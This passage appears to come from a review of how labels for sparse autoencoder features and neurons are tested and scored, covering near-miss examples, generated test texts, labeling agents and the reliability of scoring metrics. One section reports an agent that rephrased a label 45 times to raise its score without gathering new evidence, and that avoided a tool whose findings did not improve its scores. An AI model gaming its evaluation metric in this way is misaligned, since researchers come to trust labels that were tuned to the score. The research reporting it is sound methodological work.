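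Researchers call it *feature absorption* when a feature seems to stand for one concept but fails to activate on some instances of it, with no clear pattern, because a second feature activates on them instead. A classifier extended each of three experts' judgments to the remaining features, giving totals of 57, 18 and 42 features with such arbitrary splits. The true number may be higher, because each expert's results included only 23% to 44% of the cases in a reference set that one of the paper's authors later labeled with help from a language model.

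The expert saw only eight examples of each feature, so feature 13143 may have other exceptions. Another expert wanted to type in new text and see whether a feature fired, since a fixed set of examples can't show how the feature responds to other text.

### Near misses from a dataset

A dataset often already contains the inputs needed to rule out a broad label. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron that responds to cartons. Its top images show cats sitting in cartons, so an explainer may label it "cat". A picture of a cat without a carton would count against that label, because the neuron responds only weakly to it.

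To find such pictures, the researchers start from each top-activating image x⁺ and search the probing dataset D for the most similar image with a below-average activation:

x⁻ = argmax ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x)⟩, over all x in D with f(x) < μ

Here φ(x) is the vector that CLIP assigns to image x, scaled to length one, and μ is the feature's mean activation over D. The mean is a loose limit, because a neuron that is active on most images may still be noticeably active when its activation is just below the mean.

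The researchers first used the near misses to help write labels. They showed a vision-language model, the explainer, nine top images and the nine matching near misses, and asked for three concepts present in all of the top images and absent from the others. For 200 SAE features, this produced an average of 529 different labels out of 600, compared with 390 when the explainer saw only the top images. The labels also correlated better with the features' activations for all but one of the explainers tested. The largest gain, more than 18%, was for a model with 38 billion parameters. One feature's top images showed women in various settings, and its near misses showed mostly men. When the explainer saw both sets, its labels were consistently about women rather than the activities in the pictures.

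*Contrastive semantic projection* (CSP) uses the same near misses to choose a label from a list. It removes from each top image's vector some of what the image shares with its near miss:

**v** = φ(x⁺) − γ ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ φ(x⁻)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. CSP adds up these vectors, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and picks the label whose text vector best matches the total.

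Suppose the vectors had only two coordinates, one for cartons and one for cats. A cat in a carton might be (0.6, 0.8) and a cat alone (0, 1). Without subtraction, "cat" matches better than "carton", by 0.8 to 0.6. The overlap between the two images is 0.8, so γ = 0.5 removes 0.4 from the cat coordinate, which leaves (0.6, 0.4) and makes "carton" the best label. With γ = 1, the subtraction removes the full 0.8 and leaves (0.6, 0).

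Bouanani and colleagues tested each label by generating images from it and measuring the feature's average activation on them, as a percentage of the feature's highest activation in the probing dataset. SemanticLens, the method that CSP extends, uses only the top images. In the last two columns, the fixed list also includes labels written by a vision-language model.

| Features | SemanticLens, fixed list | CSP, fixed list | CSP, plus labels written from top images | CSP, plus labels written from top images and near misses |
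|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 channels | 35.3 | 37.1 | 41.4 | 41.7 |
| ResNet-50 channels | 28.2 | 34.4 | 39.1 | 41.2 |
| Top-k SAE features | 50.4 | 57.2 | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| Standard SAE features | 29.0 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 35.3 |

Using near misses to choose the label raised the score by 2 to 7 points. Also using them to write the candidate labels added at most about 2 points. Unlike SemanticLens, CSP also weights images by activation, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. For ResNet-50, the score rose steadily with γ.

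A high score on this test means that the label names something that strongly activates the feature, but not that it predicts weaker activations. When Bouanani and colleagues measured the correlation with activations on real images, CSP scored 24.2% with the fixed list, while the method from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, which fits labels to the whole activation range, scored 27.6%.

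Subtraction can also remove part of the right answer. One SAE feature responded to elephants, and its near misses were other animals from the same habitat. With γ = 1, CSP removed so much of what the animals had in common that it chose "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant".

The same problem affected a model for detecting skin cancer, where the top images and near misses had an average similarity of 0.96. With γ = 1 and only the eight diagnostic classes as labels, CSP did worse than SemanticLens. But near misses still helped in writing new labels, where CSP with γ = 0.5 scored highest of all methods. Several methods labeled one feature "trichoscopic close-up", after the imaging technique in its top images. The near misses were made with the same technique, so CSP could rule out that label and chose "longitudinal nail streaks".

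In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) try to falsify a feature's label using sentences that don't activate the feature but closely resemble ones that do. For example, if a feature labeled "verbs of motion" responds only to going back, "the army pressed ahead" can show that the label is too broad. A random sentence about frozen pizza can't, because the label doesn't predict that the feature will respond to it. These harder tests revealed biases in existing labeling methods. Ma and colleagues also improved the labels by dividing each one into components, so that it could cover several meanings, and by revising it step by step along a tree of alternatives.

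A dataset may not contain the near miss a researcher needs. If every carton in it has a cat inside and every cat is in a carton, no rule for selecting images can separate the two. Bouanani and colleagues expect this problem in small or specialized datasets and suggest generating the missing images.

### Texts written from a label or its exemplars

Researchers can have a language model write test inputs instead of searching for them. The simplest approach is to ask for texts that fit the label and run them through the network under study. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to write better labels, gives the example of an SAE feature that Neuronpedia had described as responding to web development instructions. Texts written from that label did not activate the feature at all. It responded to code in the programming language Dart, and texts about Dart activated it strongly. The label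 "third-person singular verbs" also failed for another feature, which fired on the word "Hates" in film titles.

When a text fails to activate a feature, however, either the label or the feature could be responsible. The label may describe the wrong thing, or the feature may respond to the right thing only some of the time. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the label:

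1. They collected 15 exemplars per feature from 2 million tokens of text. Ten were the strongest, and the other five came from a random draw that favored high activations. Each contained the activating token and ten tokens on either side.
2. They showed these to GPT-4.1-mini and asked it for ten new texts with the same properties. For a feature that fires on "watermelon", it might write about watermelon sorbet.
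3. They ran the new texts through the model and the SAE.
4. They recorded the share of texts on which the feature fired, which is its sensitivity score.

The researchers applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 features and kept the 2,061 that had enough exemplars and still fired on at least 90% of the shortened ones. Most had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 features that scored as highly interpretable on an automated test, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

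Some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, because ten texts are a small sample. If the texts were independent, a feature that fires on 80% of similar texts would have a 3% chance of scoring 0.5 or less. Its chance of scoring 0.2 or less would be below one in 10,000, so chance can't explain the 23.

Poor imitation is also unlikely to explain why some texts failed to activate a feature. Annotators compared texts with the feature's real exemplars without knowing which texts had activated it. They judged 79% of the 62 failed texts indistinguishable from the exemplars, compared with 83% of the texts that activated the feature. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated.

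About 6% of the features with the clearest meanings failed to activate on at least half of the inputs a reader would expect them to. Even if a label such as "requests for harmful content" fits all of a feature's exemplars, a monitor based on that feature could miss most harmful requests. Rewording the label would not fix this, because it already describes the exemplars correctly. Interpretability scores are also a weak guide to which features have this problem, since their correlation with sensitivity across all 2,061 features was only 0.24.

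Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, at 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found a similar decline with size in seven kinds of SAE. Feature absorption is one possible cause, because a larger SAE has room for more specific features. A feature for mathematics may stop firing on algebra once another feature covers algebra.

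An average can still hide a specific exception. If feature 13143 fired on nine of ten texts imitating its exemplars, and failed only on one that happened to contain "state", the score would be 0.9. A researcher would have to read the failed text to notice the word.

In early trials, Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini an automatically written label along with the exemplars. The new texts were then less likely to activate the feature. The researchers think the labels were sometimes too general and led the model away from what the exemplars had in common.

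### Inserting words and paraphrasing

Researchers can also make inputs that separate two things that usually occur together. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used such inputs in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* to examine SAE features that earlier studies would have associated with reasoning. Those studies typically look for features that fire much more on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. But step-by-step solutions contain many words such as "wait", "let" and "therefore", so a feature that detects only those words would pass the same test.

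The researchers selected the 100 features with the largest difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they found the words that activated it most strongly in reasoning text and inserted a few of them into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features then became active, depending on the combination.

For features that did not react, a language model proposed what each feature might detect and wrote two kinds of counterexamples. Some were ordinary texts in the style of reasoning, such as a complaint about a coffee machine that begins with "Okay, the biggest issue". If the feature fires on these, it responds to more than reasoning, so the label "reasoning" is too narrow. Others were paraphrases that kept the logic of a solution but changed its wording. If the feature does not fire on these, the label is too broad. Because the model writes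 these texts, researchers do not have to find suitable passages in a dataset.

None of the features the researchers analyzed met their strict criteria for a genuine reasoning feature, which had to ignore superficial cues and remain stable under paraphrase. A model that searches for exceptions will probably find some for most features, and the search doesn't show how often those exceptions occur in ordinary text. The word insertions provide more systematic evidence because the researchers applied them to every feature in the same way. But scattering three words at random through a passage produces text that people don't write, so the model under study may process it unusually. To reduce this problem, the researchers sometimes inserted each cue along with the words that normally come before it.

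### Agents that test and revise labels

All these tests can become steps in a loop. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built SAGE, an agent that proposes several explanations for an SAE feature, designs tests for them and uses the measured activations to revise them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe such a loop in more detail:

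1. The agent starts with a label based on the top-activating examples, or with several rival labels.
2. For each label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar prompts that should not.
3. It runs the prompts through the model and scores the label on seven measures, including how well the label separates the two groups and how closely it matches the activating prompts in meaning.
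4. It looks at the measures on which the label did worst, writes revised labels and tests them in the same way.

The agent stops when the best label no longer changes or when it reaches a fixed number of rounds. If labels with different meanings do about equally well, it reports all of them and marks the feature as polysemantic.

The original label for one SAE feature was about expressing knowledge and understanding of technology. The agent found that the feature responded to informal French phrasing, which the top examples also contained. All four of the agent's revised labels mentioned French and ranked above the original. For another feature, labels about code and equations still competed with labels about medical and scientific terms, so the agent did not choose one.

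Marin-Llobet and Ferrando then checked how often a revised label ranked above the original:

| Model writing the labels | Features | A revised label ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83.3% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the agent could make up to four revisions. If it made all four and all five labels, including the original, were equally good, one of the revisions would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The French example is better evidence that testing can correct a label, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

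DAFI, the agent that Liu and colleagues used to compare input and output meanings, scores its input labels with two kinds of made prompt. A language model writes a set P of prompts that fit the label and a set B of prompts that are close in meaning but outside it. *Activation coverage* (Act) is the share of P that activates the feature, and *boundary rejection* (Bnd), a measure based on the work of Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, is the share of B that does not. The input score is their harmonic mean:

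S = 2 · Act · Bnd / (Act + Bnd)

A label that is too broad or too narrow lowers the score. If a feature responds to going back, the label "verbs of motion" is too broad. Perhaps three in ten of the prompts in P would involve going back, while none of those in B would activate the feature, so the score is 2 × 0.3 × 1 / 1.3, or 0.46. With the narrower label "armies in retreat", all of P would activate the feature, but so would most of B, such as sentences about returning home. If only a fifth of B stays inactive, the score is 0.33.

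DAFI also has a way to find activating inputs without searching a large collection of text. In *short-context token probing*, it inserts every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and records which ones activate the feature. On 100 features, Liu and colleagues compared labels that started from this evidence with labels that started from Neuronpedia's examples. They used the simplest template, with each token directly after the start-of-text marker:

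| Starting evidence | Input score before revision | Input score after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia examples | 82.1% | 91.4% |
| Token probing | 72.7% | 88.5% |

Real examples gave a much better first label, but revision removed most of the difference. SAGE scored 78.3% on the same 100 features. Probing works best for features that respond to particular words. It would miss a response to informal French phrasing, or to "stop" only after "don't", unless the agent changed the template.

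*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to image models, using an image generator. It begins with ten class names, five that activate a neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Llama 3.1 8B is given the list with its scores and suggests a new concept. The generator makes five pictures of the concept, and the concept's score is the neuron's average activation on them. After ten rounds, Llama also proposes a general term that covers the three best concepts. For one neuron, the loop moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting", which activated it more strongly. On average, about a quarter of LINE's final concepts were missing from the predefined vocabularies that earlier methods use.

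Zaigrajew and colleagues scored the labels on two measures. The AUC measures how well a neuron's activation separates images generated from its label from other images, with 0.5 expected by chance. The correlation is between the neuron's activations on real images and another vision model's scores for how well each image fits the label. The table compares LINE with the best of three earlier methods on each measure.

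| Model and training data | AUC, LINE | AUC, best earlier | Correlation, LINE | Correlation, best earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.057 | 0.047 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.051 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.081 | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
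| DINOv3 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.032 | 0.024 |

LINE always scores highest on generated images, which it also uses to choose labels. On real images, the correlations are close to zero for every method, and LINE scores lower than a competing method on both networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes. This may be partly because the other vision model measures only roughly what an image contains. But LINE also searches for whatever activates a neuron most, so it can favor narrow labels, just as top-activating examples do. If a neuron fires most strongly on dogs with leashes, "dog on a leash" will score higher than "dog". LINE has no near misses to show that the leash is unnecessary, so it depends on its final general term to correct the error.

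### An audit of automatic labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne wanted to know which mistakes an agent would need to fix. They examined labels for the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, written by Delphi, EleutherAI's labeling library. Nineteen labels failed at least one of their criteria:

- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described inputs for features that were easier to explain by their effect on the output.
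- Three were unclear or too long.
- Two were factually wrong. One described a feature as detecting short substrings, although it responded to tokens ending in "u".

Only nine of the 50 labels described the wrong range of inputs or the wrong pattern, so the 38% failure rate isn't the share of labels that were false. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite Tian and colleagues for the claim that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but that study found a sensitivity of 0.5 or less in only 6% of them.

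They then built an agent that could write four kinds of test: inputs that should activate the feature, inputs that should not, pairs that differ only in the supposed cause, and edge cases meant to break the current label. For one feature, the agent wrote sentences about music videos to check whether the word "video" was enough to activate it. The sentences didn't activate the feature, which responded to recorded evidence. Delphi had attributed another feature's activations to the preposition "on", but the agent found that the feature responded to nouns related to television.

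These successes did not raise the average score. On 27 features, the agent's labels averaged 81.6% and Delphi's 83.8% across detection, fuzzing and embedding scores. Labels by human experts, who could also test prompts and change a feature's activation, averaged 67.6%. The experts' labels often included qualifications that the scoring model had trouble applying. For one feature, Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" got a detection score of 97.5%, while a human label that also mentioned "thus far" and "to date" got 59%.

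An agent can have good tests available and still focus on wording its labels to raise its scores. This agent knew its scores and tried to improve them. On one feature, it tested four theories and then rephrased its label 45 times for a gain of 2%, without gathering more evidence. It also rarely used its tool for examining a feature's effect on the output, because such findings didn't raise its scores.

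The agents cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, or about $6,400 to $28,000 for an SAE with 16,384 features. EleutherAI estimated that ordinary labeling cost less than a tenth of a cent per feature, so agents make more sense for a few important features than for a whole dictionary.

### Activating inputs outside the label

An agent that writes its tests from a label can miss everything the label leaves out. In the earlier worked example, a feature fires on 100 excerpts about concept A, 600 about concept B and 300 miscellaneous ones. Suppose the label mentions only A. The agent would test texts about A, which would activate the feature, and texts about subjects close to A, which would not. It would not test B, because B is unrelated to A and nothing in the label suggests it. Activation coverage and boundary rejection would both be 1, so the label would get a perfect input score even though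 it fits only one in ten of the activating excerpts.

The top examples for Paulo and colleagues' "buff" feature led to a label about things that separate or protect. A model writing texts from that label would probably mention walls, shields and buffer zones, and might use fences as a near miss, but it would have no reason to try "Buffy" or "buffet".

Imitating the exemplars instead of the label has a similar limit, because the new texts resemble inputs that researchers already have. Tian and colleagues also used short exemplars. Features that depend on longer passages often failed on the shortened text, so the researchers excluded them, along with rare features. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs, and the sensitivity of those features remains unknown.

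Generators also limit what researchers can test. Bouanani and colleagues had no suitable image generator for skin lesions, so they could not measure activations on generated images of them. When a generator is available, its pictures of a concept may all look alike. If every generated "dog" stands on grass, a high activation doesn't show whether the neuron responds to the dog or the grass. LINE varies the camera angle and lighting to reduce this problem, but five pictures can't cover everything a word refers to. The pictures look more natural than images optimized from noise, so they are a better guide to how a neuron responds to photographs.

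Samples of real inputs can reveal meanings that nobody thought to test. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that their agent was less likely to fixate on the strongest pattern when they also gave it random examples and examples from different activation levels. In the worked example, there is a 99% chance that at least one of two random activating excerpts is not about concept A.

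## How the choice of test examples changes a label's score

Testing a label also requires choosing inputs, so the selection problem recurs. In the earlier worked example, the top twenty excerpts lead to the label "concept A", although only a tenth of the activating excerpts are about A and most of the rest are about concept B. With that label, a model can correctly classify ten more excerpts from the top of the ranking and ten on which the feature is inactive, scoring 100%. If the ten activating excerpts come from the feature's whole range instead, only one of them will be about A on average, so the model will recognize 10% of the active excerpts and 100% of the inactive ones, for an average of 55%.

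Van der Ben and colleagues took one feature from an SAE for the language model Apertus-8B and labeled it four times, using a different collection of text each time. The labels were about headings and titles, physical properties of objects, the attribution of statements, and assembly code. Each had a simulation score between 0.68 and 0.82 on the collection it came from. The researchers present this feature as an example of stable scores, but someone who read any one of the labels would not expect the other three.

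### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The simulation score pools all the tokens in the test excerpts. If a_st is the real activation at token t of excerpt s, â_st is the activation predicted from the label, and ā and m are their averages over all tokens, the score is the correlation

r = Σ (a_st − ā)(â_st − m) / √[Σ (a_st − ā)² · Σ (â_st − m)²]

Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 predict whole numbers from 0 to 10. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the two sets of excerpts they used. *Random-only* scoring used five random excerpts, and *top-and-random* scoring used five of the strongest excerpts plus five random ones.

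Random excerpts represent ordinary text better, but a sample of five will usually include none that activate a rare feature. The real activations are then all zero, and the correlation is undefined. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives a similar reason for using top-and-random scoring on its SAE features. It calls random fragments preferable in principle, but its tests covered only 640 tokens per feature, too few to include strong activations except for the most common features. Its researchers also kept a random fragment only if the activation varied within it. This excluded texts where the feature never activated, which is where many of an overly broad label's errors would occur.

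Top-and-random scoring can also give a high score to an incomplete label. In the worked example, concept B appears in 0.6% of all excerpts, so there is a 97% chance that none of the five random excerpts is about B. The label "concept A" would then fit all ten test excerpts, unless a miscellaneous excerpt happened to activate the feature. OpenAI acknowledged that even labels with high scores could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation.

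In the version of detection that EleutherAI described in 2024, the test set has five activating excerpts from each decile of activation and twenty random non-activating ones. A model sees five of them at a time. Since there are 50 active excerpts and only 20 inactive ones, a model that always answered "yes" would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore used balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ (share of active excerpts accepted + share of inactive excerpts rejected)

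Always answering "yes" scores 50% on this measure.

For fuzzing, EleutherAI took seven activating excerpts from each decile and marked the active tokens in five and inactive tokens in the other two. The researchers read through the results and found that the scoring model was very bad at recognizing the incorrect marks.

The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score. EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini would cost about $125 for detection or fuzzing and $4,700 for simulation. All three methods are better at catching overly narrow labels than overly broad ones. For example, if the label "the word *stop*" is too broad, a model that predicts activation on every "stop" can still get a high simulation score. Detection seldom catches the error either, because random non-activating excerpts rarely contain "stop".

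### Rare features and balanced tests

Most features are inactive on most text, while a balanced test gives active and inactive excerpts equal weight. Suppose a feature fires on 1% of excerpts, and its label matches 90% of the active excerpts and 5% of the inactive ones. The balanced accuracy is (90% + 95%)/2, or 92.5%. In 10,000 ordinary excerpts, the numbers would be:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
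|---|---|---|---|
| Label matches | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Label does not match | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 excerpts that match the label activate the feature, or about 15%, so predicting activation from the label would be wrong for most of the excerpts it matches. The 92.5% still correctly measures how well the label separates active from inactive excerpts when both are equally common.

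Correlation depends on the mix of excerpts in the same way. If the label and the feature are each scored only as present or absent, their correlation is 0.85 on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts, but 0.36 on the 10,000 ordinary excerpts.

A small test can also miss that a label is too broad. With twenty random inactive excerpts, as in EleutherAI's test, there is a 36% chance that the label matches none of them and looks perfectly specific. The label would have to match fewer than 0.91% of inactive excerpts for even half of its matches to activate the feature. Researchers would need hundreds of inactive excerpts to estimate a rate that low, although near misses could reveal this problem sooner.

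### Errors in the best-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled only from neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, since these labels should have been the most reliable. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed twenty words or phrases that fit the label and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered it. In a manual check, over 95% of the test sentences were valid.

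The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fit their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the text that activated the neurons. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday, but not on "Thursday" in another sentence. A neuron for colors responded to violet and pink but not to magenta. Labels from randomly chosen neurons had a combined score of zero, compared with 0.56 for the real labels, so GPT-4's labels did contain information.

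The 50% figure may be partly due to how the researchers defined firing, which included any activation above zero, however weak. A label that described only a neuron's strong activations would miss many of the weak ones, even if it were right about the activations that matter most to the model. The 64% figure is harder to explain this way, because those neurons did not fire at all on more than a third of the phrases that their labels named.

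The researchers also show how a label can be half wrong and still get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its label is "years 2000 and 2001". The error can show up only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the label would get a perfect score in almost every test. Writing test sentences from the label exposes the error, because about half of them will contain "2001".

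A separate experiment tested whether the neurons represent the concepts in their labels. GPT-2 XL completes the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". The researchers made such swaps in tasks involving numbers, verb tense and capital cities. They compared neurons chosen using GPT-4's labels with random neurons, and with neurons whose activations tracked the concept in the test sentences.

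On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label had no more effect than the random ones. Choosing neurons by labels about numbers worked somewhat better, but still far worse than choosing them by their activations. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted, so some of the failure may come from studying single neurons rather than from the labels. According to Atkinson and Feucht, however, Bills and colleagues had found their score to be a reasonable substitute for a more resource-intensive test of how well the simulated activations preserved the model's output. That test measures how well a label accounts for a neuron's overall effect, whereas Huang and colleagues asked whether the neuron carries one particular concept.

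### Four measures of fit

A single score can't show whether a label is too broad, too narrow or simply about something else. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore use four measures, which differ mainly in where the test texts come from:

- *Clarity* compares the feature's activations on texts that a model writes from the label with its activations on random natural texts.
- *Responsiveness* asks whether natural texts that express the concept activate the feature more than those that don't.
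- *Purity* asks whether the natural texts that activate the feature most strongly all express the concept.
- *Faithfulness* asks whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the concept more often.

Clarity and responsiveness both rescale the AUC as |2·AUC − 1|, which is 0 if the concept makes no difference and 1 if it separates the texts perfectly. Because of the absolute value, a feature that is consistently lower on texts with the concept also scores well, which is useful for neurons that represent a concept with negative values.

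To measure purity, the researchers rank the natural texts by activation and compute the average precision, Σⱼ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ, where rⱼ is the share of all concept texts found among the top j texts, and pⱼ is the share of the top j texts that are concept texts. If three texts express the concept and rank first, second and fifth, the precision at those ranks is 1, 1 and 0.6, and the average is 0.87.

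Faithfulness is (R_max − R₀)/(1 − R₀), or zero if that is negative, where R₀ is the share of continuations about the concept when the feature is off and R_max is the highest share at any other setting. If turning a feature up raises that share from 10% to 25%, its faithfulness is 0.15/0.90, or about 0.17.

A feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" shows why one measure isn't enough. The label "belt" scored high on responsiveness and purity because the natural texts that activated the feature mentioned belts. It scored low on clarity because the feature activated only weakly on texts a model wrote when asked to write about belts.

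Puri and colleagues also examined labels that Choi and colleagues had written for Llama 3.1 8B neurons. Many had high simulation scores but low purity. Keeping only the 10% with the best simulation scores barely improved clarity or responsiveness, and purity got worse. An engineer who selected labels by simulation score would tend to keep labels for neurons that also respond strongly to things the labels don't describe.

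The table compares four ways of labeling SAE features in Gemma 2 2B:

| Source of the labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's published labels | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Distinctive words in activating texts | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Words the feature promotes | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| The researchers' own labels from top examples | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

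The researchers' own method scores highest on three measures, but they had used FADE to improve its prompts, which gave it an advantage in this comparison. Labels based on promoted words have the highest faithfulness, as expected of labels that describe outputs. Giving the explainer 50 examples instead of 5 raised clarity only from 0.56 to 0.60 and purity from 0.67 to 0.71.

The scores also depend on the model that rates the natural texts. It rates each text 0, 1 or 2, and the researchers discard the ambiguous 1s, which probably makes the labels look better than they are. They compared their usual rater, GPT-4o mini, with the larger GPT-4o. The smaller model agreed on 93% of the 243,000 texts that GPT-4o rated 0, but disagreed on the other 16,000 or so. That is about the same as the number of texts both models rated as clearly expressing the concept. Discarding the 1s may remove many of these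 errors, but any that remain can have a large effect when a concept is rare.

### Asking people about all the inputs

Human raters usually see only a neuron's strongest inputs. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that this doesn't test weaker activations, or whether other inputs that fit the label activate the neuron. They instead estimate the correlation between activation and concept over the whole probing dataset D:

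ρ = (1/|D|) Σᵢ (aᵢ − μ_a)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σ_a σ_c)

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i, cᵢ is the probability that the concept appears in that image, and the μ's and σ's are means and standard deviations. Having three people check every image would cost about $600 for one label. A small random sample would be cheaper, but it might contain no images of the concept.

The researchers solve this with *importance sampling*. They first use SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, to estimate how strongly the concept appears in each image. They then sample image i with a probability that grows with |âᵢĉᵢ|, where âᵢ is its activation and ĉᵢ is SigLIP's estimate, each measured in standard deviations from the mean. This favors the images that contribute most to the correlation. To keep the oversampling of strong activations from biasing the estimate, they divide each image's contribution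 by how much they oversampled it. An image that is ten times as likely to appear as in a random draw counts a tenth as much.

The other difficulty is that raters make mistakes. In a test on clear concepts such as "lizard", crowdworkers gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. At that rate, if 50 of 50,000 images show a lizard, one rater checking all of them would find about 44 of the lizards and wrongly mark about 6,500 other images. A majority vote of three raters would still wrongly mark about 2,300.

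The researchers use Bayes' rule to account for how rare the concept is. If raters have a 13% error rate and the prior probability of a lizard is 1%, an image that all three raters mark as a lizard has a 75% chance of showing one. If only two of the three mark it, the chance is 6%, but a majority vote would treat it as certainly a lizard. *Beyond Top Activations*, the 2026 conference version of this work, reports that importance sampling needs about 13 times fewer images for the same accuracy and that Bayes' rule needs about three times fewer ratings. Together, they reduce the total number of ratings about fortyfold.

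The researchers used this procedure to compare labels for 100 random neurons in each of two image models. Linear Explanations, which fits concepts to the whole activation range, had the highest average correlation, at 0.21. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which choose a concept from a list, scored 0.15 and 0.13. MAIA, a language-model agent that can run its own experiments, scored 0.11, and Describe-and-Dissect, which writes labels from the top images, scored 0.10.

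There are reasons to be somewhat cautious about the lead of Linear Explanations. Oikarinen and Weng, who developed the method, also worked on the evaluation. The tested version learns its labels from SigLIP's outputs, and these scores also use SigLIP's estimates as the prior in Bayes' rule. With the same prior for every image, Linear Explanations still ranked first for both models, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant. With either prior, the best single concept explained only a small part of the average neuron's activations.

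### Repeating a test with other choices

Even a sensible test is of little use if its result changes whenever someone repeats it. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues measured how consistent four scores are: simulation, detection, fuzzing and FADE's purity. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with roughly 250 features in most comparisons, and changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

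- **Corpus.** They used a mixed collection called the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code.
- **Draw.** They drew ten texts at random from a feature's 100 strongest, five times over, and wrote and scored a new label each time.
- **Explainer.** They had Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini label the same exemplars.
- **Wording.** They compared each label with three paraphrases of it on the same test texts.

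The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

The between-feature variance σ²_between reflects how much features differ from one another, and σ²_within reflects how much one feature's score changes between repetitions. An ICC near 1 means that repeating the test gives each feature nearly the same score. In this invented example, two possible repetitions have the same average as the original test:

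| Feature | Original test | Similar repetition | Reversed repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| ICC with original | | 0.95 | −1 |

A true ratio of variances can't be negative, but an estimate of it can be if a single feature's scores vary more between repetitions than scores vary between features. A paper that reported only the average of 0.6 wouldn't show that the best and worst features had swapped ranks.

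The table shows the study's results, with Pythia before the slash and Apertus after it. The researchers follow the convention that an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
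| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly change when a label is paraphrased, so they do measure something about its meaning. Fuzzing scores do change with the wording. But when the researchers drew new examples, the ICC for simulation and purity fell to about zero. One Pythia feature got almost the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, in all five draws. Its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score stayed at 0.65. Since the label hardly changed, the test texts must have caused most of the difference in the simulation score.

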